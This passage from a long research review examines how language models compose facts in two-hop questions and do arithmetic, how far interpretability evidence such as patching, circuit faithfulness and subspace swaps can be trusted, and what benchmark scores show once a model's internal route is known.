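The revised paper says that no shortcut could produce this result. That is convincing for programming languages, but another of its examples gives Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth as Finland, which a model could guess from her Finnish surname. The average covers 17 sets of invented facts, so guesses like this probably don't account for the whole average.

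The paper concludes that a model can compose two separately learned facts as long as one of them is natural. Its experiment supports this only when the natural fact comes second, because it didn't test a natural fact followed by an invented one. Other experiments suggest that the order matters.

Putting both invented facts in the same training document also raised accuracy above zero. But the researchers point out that the names Russ and Showing then occur together, so the model could learn to link them directly. The higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model combined the two facts.

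### Composition that arrives late

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial world of 2,000 entities, with 20 random facts about each. The model had to learn the rule

(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) → (h, r₁, r₂, t)

where h is the starting entity, b the bridge, t the answer, and r₁ and r₂ the relations. If Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The training data contained all 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop facts, about a third of the possible ones.

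After 14,000 training steps, the model had memorized its training data but had never answered more than 9 percent of unseen two-hop questions correctly. The researchers kept training for about 50 times as many steps, and accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

The delay depends on the ratio of two-hop facts to single-hop facts in the training data. With 18 two-hop facts for each single-hop fact, the model reached 97 percent accuracy before it had finished memorizing the training data. Making the artificial world larger while keeping the ratio fixed did not change the delay.

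Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how many facts the model has to store for each route. Memorizing every answer requires storing 40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 facts. Composition requires at most 80,000, because the model needs no more than two copies of each single fact. During training, the model first memorizes the answers, then slowly shifts to composition, which requires fewer stored facts. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, encourages this shift, and stronger weight decay shortened the delay.

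The same count may help explain the two-hop curse. Balesni and colleagues' training data contains 1,386 single facts and 450 two-hop answers, so memorizing everything means storing 1,836 facts. Composing the answers means storing the 1,386 single facts and a second copy of 450 of them, which is also 1,836, so composition saves no storage. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge in the revised paper that their ratio of two-hop to single facts may have put too little pressure on the models to learn composition.

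In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers a model needed grew linearly with the number of hops, but the amount of training data it needed grew exponentially. The data requirement may grow this fast because the number of chains also grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues' artificial world, for example, has 40,000 single facts, 800,000 two-hop chains and 16 million three-hop chains.

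### Why the second fact needs a second copy

Wang and colleagues kept 5 percent of the single facts out of all two-hop training examples. The model learned these facts individually but could not combine two of them, even after 2 million training steps.

The researchers used the logit lens and activation patching to find out why. When the model processes "Barack's wife", its early layers look up Michelle and store the result at the token for the first relation by layer 5. The later layers then combine Michelle with the second relation to look up 1964. Because this lookup happens after layer 5, the later layers need their own copy of the fact that Michelle was born in 1964.

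The early layers can look up when Michelle was born if that is the whole question, so training creates a second copy of this fact in the later layers only if some two-hop example requires it there. The second hop cannot use a fact that the model has only seen by itself.

A comparison task supports this explanation. The same kind of model had to identify the older of two people, which also takes two facts. But neither lookup depends on the other, so the early layers can do both in parallel and one copy of each fact is enough. This time, after a similar delay, the model succeeded even with facts it had never used in a comparison.

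*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports the same explanation with measurements of how much information models can store. The measurements suggest that a model must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but not if it writes out the steps. This makes sense, because the bridge entity becomes ordinary input once the model writes it down.

The explanation fits both of Balesni and colleagues' main results. No two-hop example used the facts in their 243 test pairs, so training did not push the later layers to store them. By contrast, a natural fact about Scala may well have been the second step in many sentences in the original training data. If this is right, models should fail when the first fact is natural and the second is invented.

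Knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model, gives less consistent evidence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, compared several editing methods. After edits with ROME, which rewrites a fact where the model appears to store it, GPT-2 XL recalled 61.5 percent of the new facts but answered only 17.8 percent of the two-hop questions that depended on them. Fine-tuning the whole model gave 52.9 percent recall and 42.0 percent on two-hop questions, as one would expect if ROME had missed a second copy of each fact. But in the larger GPT-J, ROME scored 32.9 percent on two-hop questions and fine-tuning scored 12.6 percent. Spreading an edit over more layers evidently doesn't always make the new fact more usable in two-hop questions.

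### The right layers but the wrong form

Balesni and colleagues tried to force their models to store the first fact of each pair in earlier layers than the second, but the models still failed to combine them. Adding a loss that encouraged the models to make the bridge readable in a middle layer didn't help either, although a similar loss had taught a small transformer to multiply. The bridge became readable for the training questions but not for new ones.

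The researchers suspect that the bridge has to serve as both an output and an input. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to represent Hay in a form suited to writing the name. Looking up where Hay was born requires a form suited to input, and the two forms may not match.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed a similar explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026). They repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment but varied the two facts separately. The table shows their results for test questions. A "practised" fact is one that appeared in two-hop training examples.

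| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model | Looped model, Wikidata text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | learns fully | 100% | 100% |
| Not practised | Practised | improves later | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Not practised | stays near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Not practised | Not practised | stays near chance | 84% | 66% |

The standard model fails only when the second fact is unpractised. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is because single facts don't train the later layers to look up an answer from a bridge. In a question about one fact, the early layers find the answer by layer 5, and the later layers only convert it into output, a step that a single matrix can reproduce almost perfectly.

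To test this, the researchers continued training only the layers from layer 5 up on the unpractised single facts, presenting each entity and relation as an internal vector instead of a token. Although this training included no two-hop questions, it substantially improved the model's answers to questions with an unpractised second fact.

This is the best evidence for the mismatch, and it connects the two explanations. The extra training in effect gives the later layers the missing second copy, in a form they can look up from the bridge. Balesni and colleagues may have put the second fact in the right layers without making it accessible in that form.

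The looped model in the table needs no second copy because it runs the same four layers twice. Both passes use the same stored facts, so the bridge from the first pass has to resemble an ordinary input to the second. These representations became similar, with a cosine of 0.81 compared with about 0 in the standard model. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing layers helps, though slowly. Looping is also only a partial remedy. With a Llama-style design, the looped model got only 54 percent of the artificial questions right when neither fact was practised.

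### When both facts are in the prompt

If a prompt states both facts, the model doesn't have to store either in its weights, because attention heads in any layer can read them from the text. Llama 3 8B answered some of Balesni and colleagues' questions this way without fine-tuning, even though the prompt also contained the facts from ten other pairs. But a model still has to learn to find the first fact and use it to find the second.

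Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, tested this on models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of text. The test has three sentences giving people's birth years, three stating that someone else was born in the same year as one of these people, and a final question about the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3 percent.

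Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than that, scoring about 50 percent. If they guessed whenever they failed to follow the link, they followed it only a quarter of the time. Their advantage mostly disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt. In a similar test without the link, all the models recalled a stated birth year almost perfectly, so the difficulty lies in following the link.

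These models had no instruction tuning or special training in reasoning, so their results don't carry over to deployed models. Llama 3.1 8B, for comparison, was trained on about 15 times as many tokens.

This failure seems more likely to come from a lack of suitable training than from a lack of layers. When a prompt contains distracting statements, pretrained models often guess among the plausible conclusions of a simple two-step argument. After a few steps of fine-tuning on such arguments, they become almost perfect. A three-layer transformer can learn the task from scratch. It guesses at first, then abruptly starts to retrieve the bridge in its early layers and use it to find the answer.

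Allen-Zhu recommends including such examples early in pretraining, because new reasoning skills can be hard to add later. The rapid success of fine-tuning is compatible with this advice, because a model that quickly learns one narrow type of question may still not follow links in other kinds of text.

### Why large models succeed on some questions

Large pretrained models can reach Austin by using Texas as an intermediate step, and they combine facts far more often when the bridge is a country than when it is a year. A plausible explanation is that a model must learn during training to use the second fact as a second step. Many texts refer to a country indirectly and then mention its capital or language, so training on them would favour storing these facts in the model's later layers. Few texts require the reader to work out a person's birth year and then recall who won a Nobel Prize that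 year. A model may therefore be able to name the winner when asked directly but be unable to use that fact as a second step.

Back-patching corrected some failures in Biran and colleagues' experiments, which also fits this explanation. It returns the bridge to earlier layers, so the model can use it to retrieve facts stored there, much as a looped model can on its second pass. But none of these studies located two copies of the same natural fact in a large pretrained model, so the explanation remains an extrapolation from small models.

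## How far these findings can be trusted

The best evidence on addition and two-step questions comes from interventions. But several explanations can pass the same intervention test, scores can depend on small choices in the test's design, and a swap can produce the predicted answer for a reason other than the proposed one.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the explanation of a network is identifiable, meaning that the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

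The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be labelled consistently as logical operations in 535.8 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons where swapping activity had the effects each algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways to map the algorithms onto neurons that matched these predictions perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

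The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for those that started from algorithms. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. Apart from noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little data for ruling out wrong explanations. Anthropic's researchers could check their addition features against 10,000 sums. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained a network on up to four tasks at once, and a language model performs far more. Still, they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why. This seems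 right, because listing all the circuits in a language model is infeasible.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic reply, which accepts several explanations if each one lets people predict or control the network. This standard is enough for the claim that replacing Texas with California changes the answer to Sacramento, but not to settle whether a model adds with a bag of heuristics or an algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle such questions either, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments.

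According to the theoretical paper *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even if a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, that does not necessarily establish where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), also theoretical, notes that a given network and a given algorithm can be mapped to each other in more than one way. A successful country swap is therefore better evidence that the answer can depend on the country than that the model stores the country in exactly those directions.

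### What a faithfulness score depends on

A circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. Its task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the right name:

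faithfulness = [Mary's score − John's score, circuit] / [Mary's score − John's score, full model]

The circuit's discoverers reported a score of 87 percent. Miller and colleagues got scores from below 0 to above 100 percent by varying whether they ablated whole components or only the connections between them, whether they substituted averages or values from another prompt, and whether they did so at every token. The version closest to the discoverers' hypothesis had a median score well above 100 percent, which means that the circuit typically gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did.

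A circuit's faithfulness score depends even on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and 1 point on another, while the circuit does so by 3 and 2. Averaging the points across prompts, then dividing the circuit's average by the full model's, gives a faithfulness of 100 percent. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average to 137.5 percent. Some single prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model scored the two names almost equally.

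Miller and colleagues don't dismiss the scores as meaningless, but argue that researchers need to state their ablation method because it partly defines the task. Setting the components outside the circuit to zero also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to supply it. Replacing them with their averages over similar prompts keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names.

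Nikankin and colleagues also substituted averages when they tested their arithmetic circuits. The high faithfulness they report probably reflects how well those circuits produce the right number, not whether they detect that the answer should be a number. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method, so a higher percentage in one paper than in another doesn't mean a better circuit.

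### Swaps that open an unused path

A swap can produce the predicted answer through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It turns a number x into three internal values and then into an output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

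The value h₁ changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The value h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, takes 5 as the donor, and swaps only the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The internal values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The swap has turned a difference in h₁, which the network ignores, into a value of h₂ that never occurs naturally, so the output is misleading evidence that this direction carries x.

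Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task with John and Mary. Swapping one learned direction inside the MLP of layer 8 removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the right name. Without the part of that direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the swap removed only 13.5 percent. Replacing the MLP's entire activity slightly strengthened the preference, so this MLP doesn't normally carry the information. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent. (Above 100 percent, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

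Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed learned subspace swaps, replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that such cases are facts about how networks represent information, not illusions, and that the check can also reject good directions. In the small network, removing the ineffective part of the h₃ direction lowers the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8, but only because the remaining direction is shorter than unit length. At unit length, the output is 5 again for both h₃ and the misleading direction, so this network can't show whether the check works.

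Wu and colleagues also object that the swaps in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they would count as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. A high success rate would answer the objection about weak effects, but it wouldn't show that the model normally uses the path.

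The main swaps for addition and two-step questions hold up fairly well against this concern. The calendar swaps in Llama 3.1 8B and the state swaps in Gemma 3 4B were made in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the problem because everything the model has computed so far at a token passes through it. In Gemma, copying the entire activation worked about as often as swapping the state alone. This concern applies more to the experiments that set sums on the number circles, because they needed ten times the natural strength.

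### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Learned subspace swaps usually rely on a rotation, which is a linear map, although a model might encode a variable in a more complicated way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that allowing any map at all makes the test uninformative, because under certain conditions some map aligns any algorithm for a task with any network that performs the task. The main conditions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

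This is because, if a layer still identifies the input, the map itself can read the input, run the algorithm and write back whatever state produces the required output. A probe is misleading in the same way when it adds two numbers that the model has only copied.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a task like the one with John and Mary. The maps reached 100 percent accuracy even on untrained models with random weights.

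Testing on new items offers some protection, since the flexible maps did poorly on names absent from their training data. Restricting the maps to linear ones also helps, because their accuracy roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's progress during training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model.

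*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also supports the use of linear maps. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable that the model encodes non-linearly. The number circles fit this pattern, because each circle lies in a plane that a linear map can find.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can mislead, because some link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone failed on tasks that needed a more expressive map, but adding another linear map to the rotation increased the risk of such false links.

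### Which prompts and which models

Many studies use only prompts that the model answers correctly. This makes sense for studying how a model gets right answers, but it leaves few prompts if the model is weak. The published attribution graphs are also a selection of successes, and these may come from the prompts with the simplest routes.

Most arithmetic studies also keep to numbers that fit in one token. In their logit lens study, Baeumel and colleagues used no number above 520, because both of their models have a single token for every number up to 520. One of those models, GPT-2 XL, could hardly do arithmetic, so their main account describes only GPT-NeoX-20B. GPT-NeoX-20B got at most 12 percent of answers right when given three numbers to add or subtract instead of two, so its method for two numbers evidently doesn't extend reliably to three.

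The studies also cover a narrow range of models. The main results on heuristic neurons, digit circuits, the 28 shared addition neurons and single-digit editing come from Llama 3 8B and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Agreement among these results is therefore weaker evidence about language models in general than it would be if the papers had studied more varied models.

The findings on latent composition extend to larger models better than the arithmetic findings do. Swapping the intermediate concept redirected a larger share of answers in Claude Opus 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5, and two models with over 70 billion parameters have attention heads that matter for two-hop questions. In arithmetic, digit swaps succeeded less often in Llama 3 70B than in the 8B model, and the number circles explained much less of the answer in Gemma 4 12B than in Llama 3.1 8B. Size may not be the cause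 of the Gemma result, because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time.

Much less is known about models trained to reason in writing. The best evidence comes from counting, where the final answers of two small models depended on the lists they had written. It doesn't show how the models computed each step. It is also unclear whether training a model to reason changes how it does a small sum in a single forward pass. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's addition circuit before and after such training.

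### Benchmarks, registered claims and predicted errors

Shared benchmarks let researchers compare interpretability methods on the same models and tasks. MIB, for example, tests methods for finding circuits and methods for finding variables. Its test for a carry showed that an apparent success was false.

A benchmark can also give misleading results about the methods it compares. Miller and colleagues re-examined a test in which three automatic methods had apparently failed to recover the known circuits of two tiny transformers. The reference circuits were defined for ablations that set activations to zero, while the methods substituted values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

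Some researchers, including He and colleagues and Shalev Merin, now register claims or experiments in advance. Registration makes it harder to try many interventions and report whichever one works, which matters when there are hundreds of possible back-patches to try. It doesn't help if the test is flawed, because a swap through a path the model doesn't use could still appear to confirm a registered claim.

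Sharkey and colleagues set a more demanding standard. They define understanding how a network makes decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. A good test is therefore to predict which new problems a model will get wrong. The studies of carrying come close to this. A model with a limited look-ahead should make errors on certain sums, and both the one-layer model of Quirke and Barez and the language models in *The Lookahead Limitation* had trouble with those sums. Predicting errors can also help to choose between explanations that fit all of a model's correct answers, if those explanations predict different errors.

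## What a benchmark score measures once the route is known

Suppose a model gets every question right on a test of 500 two-digit sums. Someone could take the score as evidence that the model got these 500 sums right, that it would do as well on other two-digit sums, or that it can add. The first claim requires only a correct answer key. The other two go beyond the sums tested, so whether they hold depends on why the model succeeded.

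Even so, the testers may not need evidence from inside the model to support the claim about other two-digit sums. If they drew the 500 sums at random from the 8,100 possible, and the model wasn't specially trained on those 500, they can be 95 percent confident that it gets more than 99 percent of all two-digit sums right. This holds even if the model memorized the whole addition table.

Benchmarks often don't meet these conditions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17 percent used random sampling for any of their items, and 27 percent relied at least partly on easily available data. Contamination is also a problem, since a single copy of the test data in the training text can inflate a model's performance, according to work that Barez and colleagues cite.

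The claim that the model can add goes furthest beyond the test, because addition isn't limited to two digits. Knowing the route matters most for this claim, because it lets us predict where the model will start to fail. The model would have earned a perfect score on the original two-digit test with a memorized table, a single carry or a carry through every column, but only the last method works for every three-digit sum.

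Bean and colleagues give an example from the AIME. Competitors can't use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score on these problems therefore wouldn't predict success with larger numbers.

The review's main subject is construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what a benchmark is meant to measure. About 53 percent of the benchmark papers presented any evidence of it. The figure is approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the papers that two of them coded. Bean and colleagues write that for many phenomena, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right, but none of their eight recommendations includes gathering evidence from inside the model.

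### An invented test of 100 questions

Suppose a model answers 100 two-hop questions, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", without written steps and gets 60 right. Researchers then remove the first entity, here Dallas, from each question, and the model still gives the right answer to 20 of the 60. For the remaining 40, they try to change the answer by changing the bridge entity in the activations. The answer changes as predicted for 25 questions. For the other 15, they find no bridge entity that affects the answer.

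| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 60 | Right answers to these questions |
| 40 | Right answers that the model doesn't also give without the first entity |
| 25 | Right answers for which an experiment shows that changing the bridge entity changes the answer |

For a new test built in the same way, the best prediction is 60 percent, with a margin of error of about ten points because there are only 100 questions. (Only 16 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.)

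The 40 is more useful for predicting results on questions without this shortcut. The 20 questions that the model can answer without the first entity can't distinguish composition from the shortcut, so the total should exclude them too. If the model can't answer any of the others that way, its score is 40 out of 80, or 50 percent. The 40 may still include other shortcuts, such as a direct link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono, which removing the song wouldn't reveal.

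The 25 comes closest to measuring the named skill, combining two facts. To turn it into a success rate, the researchers also need to know for how many questions the model knew both facts, as in the four-part check for the "Superstition" question. If it knew both for only 50 questions, 25 successes would mean it combined them at least half the time.

The 20 shortened questions are better evidence of a shortcut than the 15 missing bridges. The researchers saw the model produce those 20 answers without the first entity, whereas in the other 15 cases they only failed to find a bridge. The model may have represented the bridge somewhere they didn't change, as when Huang and Wang swapped only one direction for Canada, or it may have had a second route that was enough to produce the answer by itself.

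Even if the model used a bridge for all 40 questions, a test that detected only 62.5 percent of bridges would find 25 on average and miss 15. In Anthropic's swaps on two-step prompts, the expected answer became the model's first choice in 54 to 70 percent of trials, so a miss rate this high is quite possible.

Evidence that a model can use a shortcut doesn't show that it does. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models could get many of the answers right from only one of the two sentences, but Srikanth and Rudinger found in 2022 that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on these single-sentence cues.

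Some of the 20 answers may likewise have come from composition when the model saw the full question. If the researchers rewrote those 20 questions to block the shortcut, without making them harder in other ways, the model might get from 40 to 60 of the 100 questions right. It could originally have reached from about 25 to 60 answers through a bridge, or somewhat fewer if some of the swaps worked through a path the model doesn't normally use.

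### Internal evidence or better test items

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability can be a form of evaluation, because two models may behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle heuristics. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) make a similar argument in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, using the example of a doctor who consults a model about an unusual case. The model could score 95 percent on a diagnosis benchmark while relying heavily on shortcuts. The doctor could look at its record on similar cases, but to know which cases are similar she would need to know the disease, which is what she is asking the model. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that trust in a new case must rest on something inside the model that persists across cases.

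The same problem arises in arithmetic. The sums 147 + 245 and 147 + 255 seem equally hard, but only the second is a problem for a model that looks just one column ahead. Testers who don't know about this limit would probably put both sums in the same category.

One could reply that testers can discover such differences by varying the items. Baeumel and colleagues did this when they sorted sums by carry pattern and compared the errors. *Position* (2026), which favours behavioural tests, treats interpretability as a complement to them. Tests identify a pattern of behaviour, and researchers then use interpretability to investigate how the model produces it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar items, without reference to the internal route.

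Correlations between tests can also help show what a score measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the idea that scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate strongly with each other and less with scores on tests of other abilities. Checking these correlations can reveal a test that measures something unrelated to the rest, but not a shortcut that works on all of them, because the scores would still correlate.

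*PotARCin* (2026) shows how much varied test items can affect scores. It uses puzzles from ARC, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. It also tests whether a model can use the same rule in other ways, for a total of five dimensions. Five frontier models scored much lower when they had to show this broader competence, and the model that was weakest at producing grids was not the weakest at using the rules. Some drop is unavoidable, since a model with a 90 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59 percent of the time. *PotARCin* therefore includes checks that separate this effect from real inconsistency.

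When testers can write the items they care about and check the answers, varying the items predicts success more directly than internal evidence does. Internal evidence adds most when they can't do this or don't know what to vary. For example, two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so five given columns all add up to 9 in only one random sum in 100,000. A random test would almost never include such a sum, yet a model with limited look-ahead gets this kind of sum wrong. Anyone who knows column addition could think of including it, but nobody has a comparable list of hard cases for medical diagnosis.

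Internal evidence is also hardest to get for tasks like diagnosis. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability indispensable but says it has so far given only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than a model's high-level abilities. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that many current methods are too fragile and proposes combining them with severe behavioural tests in many contexts.

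Lee and colleagues say their case depends on better methods. They want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods, including probes and learned features, and none meets all three standards. Their table has no separate row for patching or ablation, which supply much of the best evidence on arithmetic and two-hop questions.

If internal evidence is necessary, people who have it should predict a model's behaviour on new items better than people who see only its outputs. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for this comparison, scores interpretability methods by how much they improve predictions over baselines that don't look inside the model. It also varies whether the models learned to explain their decision rules faithfully, unfaithfully or not at all. Without this control, a method could get credit for information that prompting the model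 would also have revealed.

### When a mixture of rules counts as the skill

Many of the routes models use for arithmetic combine simple rules. Whether combining them counts as the skill a benchmark is named for is partly a philosophical question. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it represents different descriptions of a thing in the same way. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such representations into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it has replaced memorized cases with a compact circuit that produces them.

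Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where 55 + 71 gives 13. The model first memorized its training examples, which were some of the 12,769 possible sums. It then developed a circuit that places numbers on circles and also works for sums outside the training set. They call this understanding "crystallized" because it is fixed once training ends, and distinguish it from "fluid" understanding, the ability to discover a new rule while solving a problem. A model that only applies learned procedures may lack fluid understanding, but in their view it can still understand addition.

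Large models rarely rely on a single compact circuit. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, and give 36 + 59 as an example. They accept that a model can use heuristics and still understand, since people use heuristics too. But they think people can override their heuristics and look for a few principles that explain many cases. A model's success doesn't show whether it relies on such principles or on many shallow rules, so they trust it less. In their follow-up, they view mixtures more favourably, saying that they can make a model more robust and accurate. They require only that sound circuits activate reliably when needed and control the output.

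*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that heuristics don't explain robust success, meaning success that would continue if circumstances were somewhat different. It cites BERT, a language model that tended to judge that one sentence follows from another when both use the same words. This rule fails for "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", since neither follows from the other.

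This objection is much stronger against BERT's rule than against the rules for arithmetic. Shared words often accompany the right answer but don't guarantee it. A rule such as "the result is even" is necessarily true of 226 – 68, and enough such rules together determine the answer. Such a mixture of rules is a procedure that works over a limited range.

It therefore seems reasonable to call such a mixture "subtraction" if one also states the range. Llama 3 8B, for example, subtracts numbers up to 300 with 96 percent accuracy when the result isn't negative. Rejecting that name because the model doesn't borrow from the next column would be what Millière and Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains the term as dismissing a capacity because the model doesn't achieve it in a recognizably human way.

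Someone who defines addition as a rule that works for numbers of any length will still deny that a model with a limited range can add. That disagreement is about the definition, not the model. Such disagreements are common. In Bean and colleagues' review, 48 percent of the benchmarks that defined what they measure used a contested definition.

A low score can also mislead. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likens the failure to count the r's in "strawberry" to a problem of perception, because the model receives a few tokens and no letters. That is a fair defence for spelling, but models also miscount lists of words that are each a single token. Beckmann and Queloz give another example from work on syllogisms, where one circuit processes the logical form correctly but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the statements override it. A developer might be able to fix this, but the low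 score still accurately reflects the wrong answers a user gets.

### Internal evidence next to a score

Few evaluations seem to report internal evidence together with scores. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) does so for whole benchmarks. It uses gradients to estimate which of a model's weights matter for a given ability, ablates those weights, and measures how the model then does on each benchmark. The resulting Ability Impact Score shows how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability. This can reveal that a supposed reasoning test depends mostly on other abilities. But it doesn't show how the model reaches any particular answer, and ablating weights can disrupt abilities other than the intended one.

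Ait Hou and colleagues' 2026 study of list counting is closer to the invented test. For each of seven models, it reports how often the answer was right and how often a probe could read the right count. A wrong answer with a readable count suggests a different problem from a wrong answer without one, although the model may not use the count that the probe reads. An equivalent two-hop study would publish the 60, the 40 and the 25 together, along with the number of questions for which the model knew both facts.

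### Scores earned with written steps or a calculator

When a model writes out its steps, how much of the evidence about routes applies to its score depends on what the model still has to do in a single forward pass.

Findings about latent composition carry over least to models that write out their reasoning. Once a model has written "Texas", it only has to recall the capital of Texas. On the SOCRATES questions, GPT-4o was far more often able to combine facts it knew when it wrote out its reasoning. The score of 25 in the invented test would therefore be a poor guide to the same model's score with written steps.

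Findings about small calculations carry over better because the model still does each one without writing out intermediate steps. As with counting, small error rates compound. If a solution needs 30 calculations and the model gets each right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 74 percent of its solutions will be free of errors unless it checks its work.

Written steps don't rule out shortcuts either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but later research found that they used surface-level shortcuts to do very well on carefully designed visual puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) checked for shortcuts by asking models to state the rule behind each puzzle. Accuracy could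 overestimate the models' competence at the intended kind of reasoning when the puzzles were given as text, while accuracy on images was dramatically lower but could underestimate that competence. A stated rule is useful evidence, though a model's explanation can differ from its method, as it did for 36 + 59.

Transcripts can also help when scores no longer separate models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts from benchmarks on which models score close to the maximum still contained information about the models' capabilities. In some domains, this information was in the models' reasoning and tool use, but not in their messages.

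Researchers can test whether the written steps determine the answer by changing them, much as they intervene on a bridge entity. For example, they could replace "Texas" with "California" in the model's own text and see whether it then answers "Sacramento". Shan and colleagues did something similar for counting when they erased the model's internal representations of the list it had written.

The developers of GSM8K gave their model a calculator because arithmetic errors could distort a test of reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend building this into the benchmark by letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates. For the problem about Tom's marbles, a model could then answer "47 + 25 − 38" without computing 34. How it adds would no longer affect the score, but it would still have to choose the right operations. GSM8K scores with and without a calculator therefore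 measure different mixtures of skills, and two models can be compared fairly only if both have a calculator or neither does.
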